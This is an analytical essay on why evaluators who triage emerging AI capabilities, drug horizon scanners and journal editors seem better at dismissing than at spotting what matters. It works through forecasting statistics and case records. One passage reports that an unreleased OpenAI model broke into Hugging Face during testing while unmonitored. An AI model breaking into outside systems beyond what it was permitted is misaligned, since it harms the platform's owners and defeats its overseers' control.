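# Asymmetric Error in Predicting Which Emerging AI Capabilities Will Matter

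## The claim and how it can be measured

When a developer finishes a new AI model, someone has to decide which of its abilities to study closely. The model may have become better at finding security flaws in software, guiding laboratory work, persuading people, working for days without supervision, and many smaller things. Studying one of these properly can require outside experts or laboratory trials, so an evaluator with a long list picks a handful and dismisses the rest, in effect predicting that each dismissed ability will matter little. Deciding which capabilities get scarce testing and safeguards first is called triage.

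People often suspect that forecasts of which emerging AI capabilities will matter err mostly in one direction. They think evaluators are reliable when they dismiss a capability, because most new capabilities come to little, but unreliable at spotting the few that turn out to matter. If so, a long record of correct dismissals is little evidence that an evaluator can recognize an important advance. People suspect the same of panels that forecast which drugs will change medicine, journal editors and technology forecasters, and those fields have had more time to check their records.

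OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a real example of such triage. An ability becomes a "Tracked Category" if evaluators can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that existing tools could not already produce and that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Five other areas, including nuclear and radiological capabilities, were listed for further research. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had tracked, on the grounds that its risks did not fit the criteria. Triage also happens within the tracked areas. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, but the expensive "deep dives" happen only when an internal advisory group wants more evidence.

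Judging whether OpenAI was right to drop persuasion requires specifying what would count as persuasion having mattered, and by when. Judging an evaluator also takes more than one case, and the usual way of counting cases comes from medicine.

### The two-by-two table

*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) applies the methods for judging diagnostic tests to a standing British early-warning system that flags new health technologies before their effects arrive. A screening test sorts people into those who seem to have a disease and those who seem not to, and a later, better test shows who had it. Similarly, a forecast sorts new technologies into those that seem likely to have an impact and those that don't, and later events show which did.

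Suppose an evaluator looks at 1,000 new advances, of which 10 will prove high-impact. The base rate, the share of all advances considered that prove high-impact, is then 1 percent. The evaluator flags 40 advances as important and dismisses the other 960. Some years later the results are in:

| | High-impact | Low-impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 34 (false alarms) | 40 |
| Dismissed | 4 (misses) | 956 | 960 |
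| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of high-impact advances that the evaluator flagged, here 6 of 10, or 60 percent. Specificity is the share of low-impact advances that the evaluator dismissed, here 956 of 990, or 96.6 percent. Both are calculated from advances grouped by outcome, whereas the predictive values are calculated from advances grouped by forecast. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged advances that proved high-impact, here 6 of 40, or 15 percent. Negative predictive value is the share of dismissed advances that proved low-impact, here 956 of 960, or 99.6 percent.

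People often confuse these measures. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* (Trevethan, 2017) compares the mistake to reasoning that because dogs tend to have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog. One of the paper's examples, a test for carpal tunnel syndrome, had a specificity of 98 percent and a negative predictive value of 96 percent. It would look excellent to anyone shown only those two figures, but its sensitivity was 5 percent, meaning it detected one in twenty patients who had the condition.

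Predictive values also move with the base rate, even when the evaluator's skill stays the same. If *b* is the base rate, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)).

If the base rate in the example rises from 1 to 10 percent while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, positive predictive value rises from 15 to 66 percent and negative predictive value falls from 99.6 to 95.6 percent. Two equally skilled evaluators can therefore have very different records if one works in a field where a larger share of capabilities matter. Sensitivity and specificity are more stable, though Trevethan warns against treating them as fixed, since they depend on the sample and on how strict the test is.

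### The always-no rule

A rule that dismisses all 1,000 advances without looking at them is right in 990 cases, or 99 percent, but finds none of the ten that matter. It also makes more correct calls than the evaluator, who got 962 of 1,000 right. Any record of correct dismissals therefore has to be compared with this always-no rule. In the example, even an evaluator whose 40 flags all went to advances that didn't matter would be right in 950 of 960 dismissals, or 99.0 percent, which is only about one percentage point below the 100 percent a perfect evaluator would score on dismissals.

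The same problem arose in 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experimental program of tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6 percent were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2 percent of the time. Finley's forecasts were still useful, since they caught 28 of the 51 tornado cases, with 72 false alarms. That same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a fairer score, which is the sensitivity minus the share of non-events that the forecaster wrongly flagged. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero, Finley scores 0.52, and the invented evaluator above would score 0.57.

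### Four different claims

"Better at dismissing than at spotting" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The weakest version of the claim is that dismissals are right more often than flags, that is, that negative predictive value exceeds positive predictive value. When few advances matter, this is true of almost any evaluator. In the example, the evaluator flags 40 advances but only 10 advances are high-impact, so positive predictive value could not exceed 25 percent even if all 10 were flagged. To test the claim, a researcher needs outcomes for the flagged advances and for at least a large random sample of the dismissed ones. With 4 misses among 960 dismissals, a random sample of 100 would contain no misses about two-thirds of the time.

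A stronger claim is that evaluators classify low-impact advances better than high-impact ones, so that specificity exceeds sensitivity. Simpson and colleagues' results show that the weaker claim can hold by a wide margin when the stronger one barely holds. The British system had a negative predictive value of 98 percent and a positive predictive value of 14 percent, but its specificity was 73 percent and its sensitivity 71 percent. The sensitivity estimate rests on few high-impact technologies, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 92 percent. Together, the four figures imply that about 6 percent of the technologies were high-impact, so predicting low impact every time would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

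Even a real gap between specificity and sensitivity can arise solely because someone flags few advances. Someone who flags 40 of 1,000 advances at random will, on average, have a specificity of 96 percent and a sensitivity of 4 percent. This gap reflects how rarely they flag anything, rather than a particular inability to recognize important advances. It is therefore more useful to compare a forecaster's sensitivity with the sensitivity expected from the same number of random flags.

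A run of misses should also be compared with what chance would produce. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, Kyle Siler and colleagues followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three journals and found that the 14 most cited had all been rejected. The journals accepted only 62 papers, while 757 of the rejected ones later appeared elsewhere. If editors had chosen 62 of those 819 papers at random, about one accepted paper would have landed in the top 14, and none would have done so about a third of the time. The accepted papers did collect more citations on average, so the editors did better than chance, which makes their missing all 14 somewhat more surprising. It is still thin evidence that editors are especially bad at recognizing the papers that will be cited most.

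Measuring sensitivity requires a complete list of the advances that later passed the bar, including those that nobody had thought to list. Collections of famous blunders don't provide this, because the collector chose the cases for being blunders. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an online discussion of experts who dismissed inventions such as the airplane and nuclear power, addresses the objection that four cases from the whole history of technology forecasting are few and unrepresentative. One participant reasonably replies that if there have been only about 100 technologies of that importance, and two of them took nearly the whole world by surprise, then the rate of surprise is at least 2 percent. This is a useful minimum, but it doesn't show how much higher the rate might be.

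Another version of the claim is that a panel scoring proposals from 1 to 10 may separate hopeless proposals from decent ones but be unable to tell good ones from exceptional ones. The two-by-two table cannot show this because it reduces every score to yes or no. Testing it requires a score and a graded outcome for every candidate, including those rejected, so that a researcher can see how well the two orderings agree near the bottom and near the top. If nearly all the strong candidates get an 8 or a 9, the scale has little room to order them, and poor agreement at the top may be due to the scale rather than the panel's judgment.

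The last version of the claim is about amounts. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, argues that forecasters who extrapolate from present abilities will badly underestimate AI's impact, because most of the future gains will come from tasks that AI cannot yet do. An underestimate is a forecast of an amount or date that proves too low or too late, which is a different error from a miss. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people in which the median respondent expected the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies to rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. The forecast was far too low, but it was not a miss, because a respondent who expected revenue to more than triple had not dismissed its growth. Testing this version takes numerical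 forecasts, dated outcomes and quantities chosen beforehand. A researcher who picks the fastest growers afterwards will tend to find underestimates even in the record of an unbiased forecaster, because of the statistics of rare successes.

An underestimate can turn into a miss, however, when someone acts on it. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, so OpenAI had identified the right area but misjudged the model's level of capability in it.

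### A bar and a date

Evaluators need to define "high-impact" before they can calculate any of these measures. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. If an evaluator dismisses a capability that then contributes to an accident that kills 200 people, the dismissal is a miss under the lower threshold but correct under the higher one.

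Other fields have their own standards for what matters, and any choice can be disputed. Siler's team counted citations, but Statsguy objects in *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research* that papers are cited for many reasons other than being groundbreaking. Simpson and colleagues asked experts to judge each technology's impact three to five years after the prediction, which they call an imperfect standard. The date of the judgment matters as much as the standard. If a forecaster dismisses a technology that takes eight years to change medicine, the dismissal counts as correct at year five and as a miss at year ten.

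Simpson and colleagues add that a warning can reduce the impact of the thing it warns about, a complication that applies fairly strongly to AI. If evaluators flag a dangerous capability (an AI ability that could enable severe harm) and the developer then builds safeguards that work, no harm follows and the flag counts as a false alarm in the table.

The forecast also needs a probability cutoff. Four years before overseeing the first nuclear reactor, the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked for a number, said 10 percent. That forecast counts as flagging the chain reaction if the cutoff is 5 percent, but as missing it if the cutoff is 50 percent. This is a practical problem for AI triage because developers seldom give such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes OpenAI for working out its detailed threat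 models only after choosing which categories to track, and calls for explicit estimates of the probability and size of each harm. Without those estimates, outsiders can later check the choice of categories only very crudely.

### Scores, use and harm

An AI capability could be said to matter when it reaches a certain test score, is widely used, or causes harm. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey had a different record on each of these outcomes. They were close on several test scores, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where they expected 40 percent and the best model got 40.7. They were too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they expected 62 percent and the result was 82. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, where they expected 88 percent and the result was 80.9. Their forecast for revenue, a rough measure of use,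 was too low by almost half.

The survey measured harm only indirectly, through OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high, and it did. The rating reflected what OpenAI thought its models could help someone do, so it could rise without anyone being hurt. A parallel question about persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category before the year ended.

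A model can score very well on a test and still find few users. Harm need not follow from wide use either, since a widely used model can do little damage and a rare ability that almost nobody uses could do a great deal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the step from capability tests to real-world impact among the questions on which the field has no consensus. A low score is also weak grounds for dismissing a capability, because it depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes rare or suppressed capabilities among those that may be hard to elicit in a laboratory, and concludes that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any one-time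 test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do.

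## Theory: why rare, large successes are hard to predict even without bias

Weak elicitation biases test scores downward. But even if evaluators erred at random, scoring advances too high as often as too low, they would still miss most of the advances at the very top, and a simple model shows why.

### A noisy score

The model has 100,000 new advances, each with a true eventual impact measured on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the impact by a fixed amount. This scale suits impacts that come from multiplying several factors, such as the number of users and the benefit to each. Logarithms turn products into sums, and sums of many independent factors tend to follow a bell curve. In the model, log-impact therefore follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0 and a variance, or spread, of 1. The evaluator can't see an advance's log-impact, and gives it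 a score equal to its log-impact plus a random error. The error is independent of the impact and follows the same bell curve.

Half of the variation in this evaluator's scores is then real and half is noise, which is fairly good. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition as an experiment and found that differences between proposals explained only 26 percent of the variation in individual reviewers' scores (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). Some of that 26 percent may have had little to do with the proposals' eventual impact.

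Now suppose high impact means the true top 1 percent, which is 1,000 advances, and the evaluator flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. On average, only about 273 of the flagged advances are high-impact, so sensitivity is 27 percent and the evaluator misses about 727. Yet 99.3 percent of its dismissals are correct, compared with 99.0 percent for the always-no rule.

The evaluator does even better when dismissing only the bottom half of the scores. A high-impact advance, meaning one in the top 1 percent by impact, scores in the bottom half only if its error is in the most negative 1 percent and is larger in size than its log-impact. When both are that extreme, the error is larger half the time. So 5 in 100,000 advances are high-impact but score in the bottom half (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/2). The bottom half contains 50,000 advances, so an advance scored there has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being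 high-impact.

Because the model is symmetrical, this evaluator is exactly as poor at finding the worst advances as it is at finding the best. Its 1,000 lowest scores would contain about 27 percent of the true bottom 1 percent, and an advance scored in the top half would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to that group. The evaluator looks superb at dismissing and poor at spotting because people usually compare how well it recognizes the bottom 99 percent of advances with how well it recognizes the top 1 percent. Anyone would find the second task harder, so a fair comparison uses groups of equal size at the top and bottom.

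Random error also shrinks when evaluators pool their judgments. If four evaluators with independent errors score every advance and average their scores, the share of the true top 1 percent that lands in the top 1 percent by score rises from 27 to 53 percent. Averaging would not reduce a bias that all four share, so the gain from adding evaluators is one way to distinguish random error from bias.

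### Why sound forecasts look timid

A score of 3 in this model doesn't justify a forecast of 3. High scores tend to go to advances that are good and were also lucky in their error, and the forecaster should allow for the luck. Given a score *s*, the relative likelihood of each possible log-impact *x* is proportional to

exp(−*x*²/2) × exp(−(*s* − *x*)²/2),

where the left-hand term reflects how common that level of impact is and the right-hand term how likely the required error is. Completing the square turns this into a constant times exp(−(*x* − *s*/2)²), a bell curve centered on *s*/2 with a variance of 1/2. The best forecast is therefore half the score. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage. In general the forecaster multiplies the score by the variance of true impact divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error, so noisier scores call for more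 shrinkage.

These forecasts are unbiased in the sense that matters to someone using them, because advances with a forecast of 1.5 have an average log-impact of 1.5. But in hindsight, the forecasts for the biggest successes look much too low. Advances that finish exactly at the top-1-percent threshold, a log-impact of 2.33, had an average forecast of only 1.16. This gap doesn't mean the forecaster's judgment needs correcting, since even a sound forecaster underestimates the cases that turn out extreme.

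Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, illustrates the same effect with supermarket sales. Any product that sold zero units on a given day had a forecast that was too high, because a sales forecast can't be negative, and the day's best sellers mostly had forecasts that were too low. Tichy recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted and comparing each group's average outcome with its forecast. This comparison can test for real pessimism about emerging capabilities, which a list of important capabilities that once had low ratings can't do. If the capabilities that forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of mattering go on to matter 15 percent of the time, the forecasters were biased.

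Judging forecasters only by extreme outcomes can reward bad forecasting. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 cases from a model of this kind and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added a large constant to the ideal forecast. Over all the cases, the extremist's average error was about four times as large as the ideal forecaster's (2.51 against 0.64). Over only the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller (1.16 against 1.35).

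In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted, but experts who expect such scrutiny only after disasters have a reason to raise false alarms.

Shrinkage also means that a sound forecaster will rarely predict high impact. If the forecaster does so only when high impact is more likely than not, an advance needs a score above 4.65, and only 50 of the 100,000 advances score that high. Thirty of those 50 predictions are correct, but the forecaster misses 970 of the 1,000 high-impact advances despite making the best possible use of the evidence. Lowering the cutoff catches more of them but also produces more false alarms.

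Similar reasoning can justify caution about adopting innovations. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, argues that if valuations of innovations are noisy and a random innovation would be worse than current practice, a firm should reject any innovation that doesn't look substantially better. In the noisy-score model, an innovation is more likely than not to be an improvement only if it scores more than twice as far above the average as current practice stands. Rasmusen also argues that more successful firms should set a higher threshold. A leading company that rejects an invention that later succeeds may therefore have been following a sensible rule.

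### When a few successes hold most of the total

So far, an error at the top of the scale has counted the same as an error at the bottom. Errors at the top count for more once log-impact is converted back into raw impact. Suppose each step on the scale multiplies impact by ten. An advance at the top-1-percent bar then has about 212 times the impact of a typical one, and the top 1 percent together account for 49 percent of all impact. The field is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases account for much of the total. Smaller steps make the tail lighter. If each step multiplies impact by only 2.7, the top 1 percent account for 9 percent of the total.

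The evaluator's ranking and 27 percent sensitivity are the same in either case, but the share of total impact held by the missed advances is very different. With steps of ten, the 727 missed advances are 0.7 percent of the list and hold about 28 percent of the total impact, while all 50,000 advances in the bottom half by score hold about 5 percent. The true bottom 1 percent hold around two millionths of the total, so failing to recognize them has almost no effect. An evaluator who is equally inaccurate at both ends can therefore do nearly all the damage by missing advances at the top. This is a good reason to worry about misses, but it isn't evidence that evaluators are biased toward making them.

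Heavy tails also produce underestimates when someone adds up sensible forecasts. With steps of ten, the average outcome for advances with a given score is about 3.8 times the median, because a few very large results pull the average up. Someone who forecasts the median for each advance will be too high about as often as too low, but will put the list's total impact at roughly a quarter of its true value.

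Researchers disagree about how much people can improve at predicting rare, high-impact events. Nassim Taleb and colleagues have attacked research on superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, as a distraction from the risk of rare catastrophes. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply, concedes that it is unclear how much the methods of that research can improve probability judgments about such events. But it finds it equally unclear how the critics can justify going to extreme lengths to avoid one kind of error without making tacit probability judgments of their own. This last point seems right, since a company trying to guard fully against every conceivable capability would still have to forecast which ones were plausible enough to count.

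### What a correct extreme call tells you

Using a formal model of forecasting, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that looking for people who predicted extreme events can select for bad judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. The people who do predict them are more likely to be overreacting to signals, according to the summary of the argument in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

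The noisy-score model can show how strong this effect might be. Two forecasters see the same scores for 100,000 advances. One halves each score to get a forecast, as the evidence warrants, and the other uses the unadjusted score. Both predict high impact whenever their forecast exceeds 2.33.

| | Halves the score | Takes the score at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of high impact | 50 | 5,000 |
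| Correct predictions of high impact | 30 | 625 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 12.5% |
| Sensitivity | 3% | 62% |
| Average squared error, all advances | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster has twice the average squared error of the other forecaster but makes about 95 percent of their combined correct extreme calls. Someone who hired a forecaster for making a correct extreme call would therefore almost certainly hire the less accurate one.

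Denrell and Fang tested the idea with two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional forecasters. Denrell's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) reports that in the laboratory, people whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their hits. The survey, run by the Wall Street Journal, asked about 50 economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average prediction. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record, with forecasts that missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4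 percent for the other analysts.

The economist Sung Won Sohn came first in a survey by predicting unusually high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two preceding surveys, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The same argument partly excuses people who dismissed things that later succeeded. Denrell thinks people were probably sensible to judge Elvis or the Beatles unlikely to succeed, given what they knew. *Predicting a hit*, a tutorial that draws on the 2010 paper, applies this to established companies that fail to see which new technologies will upend their industries. Few technologies do, so a company that bets against each of them may be judging well even if it looks slow to respond.

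The forecaster data are limited evidence. They cover seven surveys over three years and concern economic quantities for which a consensus forecast already existed. Denrell and Fang found a correlation of 0.53 between how often forecasters made correct extreme calls and how large their average error was. Daily Speculations, an investors' blog, objects that this result is partly built in, because someone who makes many extreme forecasts will by chance have both more correct extreme calls and a larger average error. That is a fair criticism of the correlation as evidence about skill, although it is also close to the mechanism Denrell and Fang were describing.

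More fundamentally, the result depends on how forecasters differ from one another. It holds when they have similar information and some of them overreact to it. If instead they all weigh their evidence correctly but some have better evidence, a correct extreme prediction suggests a better-informed forecaster. A forecaster whose scores had a quarter of the noise could trust them more, and would make about nine times as many extreme predictions as the sound forecaster in the table. Denrell's statement that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is therefore too strong as a general rule. A forecaster's full record, including the extreme predictions that failed, would usually show whether they had better evidence or were overreacting.

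Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for some jobs. The two forecasters in the table rank the advances identically, since halving every score leaves the order unchanged. On the score that Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts, the overreacting forecaster gets 0.58 and the sound one 0.03. A developer who wanted a list of capabilities worth a quick second look would find the overreacting forecaster's 5,000 flags more useful than the sound one's 50, even though the overreacting forecaster's numbers are bad.

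### Causes that would be real bias

Rarity and noise can therefore produce most of the pattern that people complain about. But other causes could make evaluators worse at spotting successes than rarity alone would, and each should affect the data in a different way.

Rare successes are hard to predict partly because success often requires many things to go right, while a single flaw is enough for failure. Suppose an advance needs ten independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance of being met. About 11 percent of such advances succeed. An evaluator with time to check three conditions will find at least one unmet in 49 percent of cases and can dismiss those with certainty. When all three are met, the chance of success rises only to 21 percent, because seven conditions remain unchecked. However careful the evaluator is, checking a few conditions can prove that an advance will fail but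 gives only weak evidence that it will succeed.

Comparing groups of equal size would reveal this. If noise were the only problem, evaluators would identify the best 1 percent and the worst 1 percent equally well. If they identify the worst much more reliably, rarity can't be the reason, and the many-conditions argument becomes a good candidate. This asymmetry lies in the evidence, but it becomes a bias when evaluators treat a fixable flaw as fatal, for example by dismissing a capability as too expensive when costs are falling quickly. Researchers can look for that bias by recording the reason for each dismissal and checking how often the capability later overcame it. Åstebro and Koehler collected roughly this kind of data for *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*. They studied a program whose experts rated new product ideas on 37 attributes,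 and collected the commercial outcomes of 559 of those ideas.

Evaluators may also mark down ideas because they are new. Boudreau and colleagues tested this in their grant competition, which a US medical school ran to find research ideas on endocrine disease. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals to each of 142 researchers, hid everyone's identity, and asked for a score from 1 to 10. To measure novelty, they had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords and counted what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features of the text, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, a small increase in novelty went with higher scores.

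Novel proposals received lower scores on average, but their scores were about as scattered as those of other proposals. This is hard to explain by noise, because if reviewers had merely found novel proposals harder to judge, the scores should have been more scattered but no lower on average.

However, the result is less solid than its size suggests. The researchers could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may be worse on average. The estimate comes from the 689 reviews for which they had full information about the authors, and it depends heavily on statistical adjustments. Without any adjustments, the difference was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove other differences that were hiding the effect, which is possible, but a reader who doubts the adjustments has little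 other evidence for it. Another finding is better supported because it rests on the random assignment. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, by about one point across the full range. We can't tell from the scores whether specialists see real flaws or are too harsh.

Later outcomes could show whether reviewers are wrong to mark down novelty. If they are, the more novel proposals should do better than others with the same score. If novel proposals are truly weaker, proposals with the same score should do equally well on average. Researchers would need to look at the extremes as well as the averages, since novel work might fail more often and still produce more of the greatest successes. A panel that scored novel work on its average prospects would then be right about most novel proposals but miss many of the ones that mattered most.

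Finally, evaluators seldom learn what happened to the things they dismissed. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research which found that authors abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals. Some of those might have succeeded, but an abandoned project produces no result that could count as a miss. This makes the record of dismissals look better than it should and gives reviewers little chance to learn that they are rejecting the wrong things. The remedy is to fund or follow a random sample of what evaluators rejected. If rarity alone explains the misses, high-impact cases should be about as common in that sample as the evaluators' own probabilities implied. AI developers can find their misses more easily than grant agencies can, because dismissing a capability doesn't usually stop the release of the model that has it. The capability can still prove important in use, but someone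 has to go back to the list of dismissed capabilities and check.

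## Drug forecasts checked against later use

An expensive new drug can upset a health service's budget for the year, so officials try to predict which drugs are coming and which will matter. In a few countries, researchers have compared those predictions, including the dismissals, with what happened.

### How the systems list, filter and flag

The Ludwig Boltzmann Institute's *Horizon Scanning in Oncology* describes a simple early-warning system for cancer drugs in Austria. Staff regularly scan nine databases and list new drugs. Every three months they filter the list by fixed criteria, usually keeping only drugs with results from a phase III trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. An expert panel then flags the drugs likely to have a substantial clinical or financial impact.

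England's system starts earlier. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) describes how staff at the Innovation Observatory, a research center at Newcastle University, search trial registries, news reports and company presentations for drugs that might reach the market within about five years. When they expect approval within three years, they notify the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund. If NICE is interested, the Observatory writes a briefing. Until November 2021 it aimed to deliver briefings 17 to 20 months before approval, and it has since aimed for as much as 24 months.

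A study that checks only the drugs on a forecasting system's own list can't find the important ones that staff left off. Researchers in Australia instead checked a cancer-drug scan, completed in October 2021, against an outside list. The scan had identified 70 percent of the relevant medicines that companies later submitted for public funding, but only 60 percent of those that the national advisory committee recommended.

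### Two small records with different errors

The British figures given earlier, with sensitivity of 71 percent and specificity of 73 percent, describe the National Horizon Scanning Centre. The percentages that Simpson and colleagues published fit the following counts, which are a reconstruction:

| | High-impact | Low-impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| Dismissed | 2 | 84 | 86 |
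| Total | 7 | 115 | 122 |

The reconstruction is probably close, because it also reproduces the published margins of error. Five hits out of seven give a 95 percent confidence interval of 36 to 92 percent, the same interval Simpson and colleagues reported. Ten out of fourteen would give the same sensitivity but a narrower interval, about 45 to 88 percent.

The Centre was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the always-no rule. But it flagged five of the seven high-impact technologies. Flagging 36 technologies at random would have found about two of them, and would have found five or more only about one time in 40. So the Centre had a real ability to spot important technologies, and its main error was the false alarm, with 31 of its 36 flags being wrong. How good that ability was is much less certain. The sensitivity would have fallen from 71 to 67 percent if the experts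 who judged the outcomes had decided that one of the five hits was not high-impact, and to 57 percent if the Centre had missed one more of the seven.

Douw and Vondeling found a different pattern when they checked Danish oncologists' predictions of which new cancer drugs would affect Danish health care. Every drug the oncologists flagged did affect it, but so did about a fifth of the drugs they dismissed. Their predictions had a sensitivity of 0.63, a positive predictive value of 1.0 and a negative predictive value of 0.79. The smallest whole numbers that fit these values are five hits, three misses, no false alarms and 11 correct dismissals, or 19 drugs in all.

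The Danish dismissals were wrong more often than the British ones mainly because 42 percent of the Danish drugs were high-impact, compared with 6 percent of the British technologies. This makes the Danish record look like the one people suspect of forecasters generally, with too many misses. The Danish oncologists missed three of eight high-impact drugs and the British system missed two of seven high-impact technologies, but the samples are too small to distinguish those rates. At a 6 percent base rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given the Danish forecasts a negative predictive value of 98 percent, as in Britain.

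The difference in false alarms is harder to attribute to chance. If the oncologists had wrongly flagged low-impact drugs as often as the British system did, they would have had about three false alarms on average, and about a 3 percent chance of having none. Even so, their perfect positive predictive value is based on only five flagged drugs, and a panel whose flags are right half the time would get all five right about one time in 32.

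### Sweden's 253 medicines

Sweden has a larger record that starts from an outside list, the applications for 253 new medicines that the European Medicines Agency processed between 2010 and 2015. The list excludes generics, vaccines and some other groups. The Swedish early-warning system had identified all 253 medicines and flagged 71 by writing early reports on them. A medicine counted as high-impact if its Swedish sales exceeded €4 million in its second year on the market, about 0.1 percent of the country's drug spending. Twenty-one medicines met this threshold, and the system had flagged 16 of them. That gives a sensitivity of 76.2 percent, a specificity of 76.3 percent and a positive predictive value of 22.5 percent.

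| | Britain (reconstructed) | Denmark (reconstructed) | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances judged | 122 | 19 | 253 |
| High-impact | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| High-impact and flagged | 5 (71%) | 5 (63%) | 16 (76%) |
| Sensitivity expected from as many random flags | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| False alarms | 31 | 0 | 55 |
| All predictions correct | 73% | 84% | 76% |
| Always-no rule correct | 94% | 58% | 92% |

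The Swedish system flagged all 12 of the high-impact drugs for cancer and immune disorders, but only four of the other nine high-impact drugs. It also flagged cancer and immune drugs more often overall, writing reports on 36 of 74, compared with 35 of the other 179. Flagging at random at those rates would have caught about half of the high-impact cancer and immune drugs and a fifth of the others. The system beat chance in both groups, but its higher flagging rate for cancer and immune drugs explains part of its perfect score on them.

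The five misses are less serious than they look. Staff knew about all five medicines and chose not to write reports on them because similar medicines were already on the market or already had reports. Two of the five, Daklinza and Harvoni, were hepatitis C drugs that followed Sovaldi, another hepatitis C drug, which the system had flagged. A health service that has prepared for one such drug needs much less preparation for the next.

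Some of the hits are also less impressive because the reports came out after European approval, by eight days for Sovaldi and by six weeks for the prostate cancer drug Zytiga. If only reports published before approval counted, the sensitivity would be 14 of 21, or 67 percent. Half of the system's reports appeared less than three months before approval, which leaves hospitals little time to plan.

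Many of the 55 false alarms may have been useful reports. Staff could flag a drug because it worked in a new way, raised safety questions or was likely to attract press attention, none of which implies high sales. The positive predictive value ranged from 12 to 35 percent with other sales thresholds and follow-up periods.

### Later evaluations and what they leave out

In 2012, Packer and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 0.92 and a positive predictive value of 0.39 for the British system. Both are better than the 2004 figures, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers worked for the system they were judging and scored its alerts against an outcome that the alerts helped to produce.

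In England, the Innovation Observatory sent NICE 693 topics between April 2017 and October 2021, each a medicine for a particular use. Khan and colleagues found that NICE had prioritized 94 percent of them. NICE was responding to the Observatory's own briefings, so the 94 percent is not an independent measure of the Observatory's positive predictive value. By November 2021 about 20 percent of the topics had been dropped or suspended, mostly because companies withdrew their applications or sent NICE no evidence. Only 70 topics, or 10 percent, had led to published guidance, although many others were still in progress.

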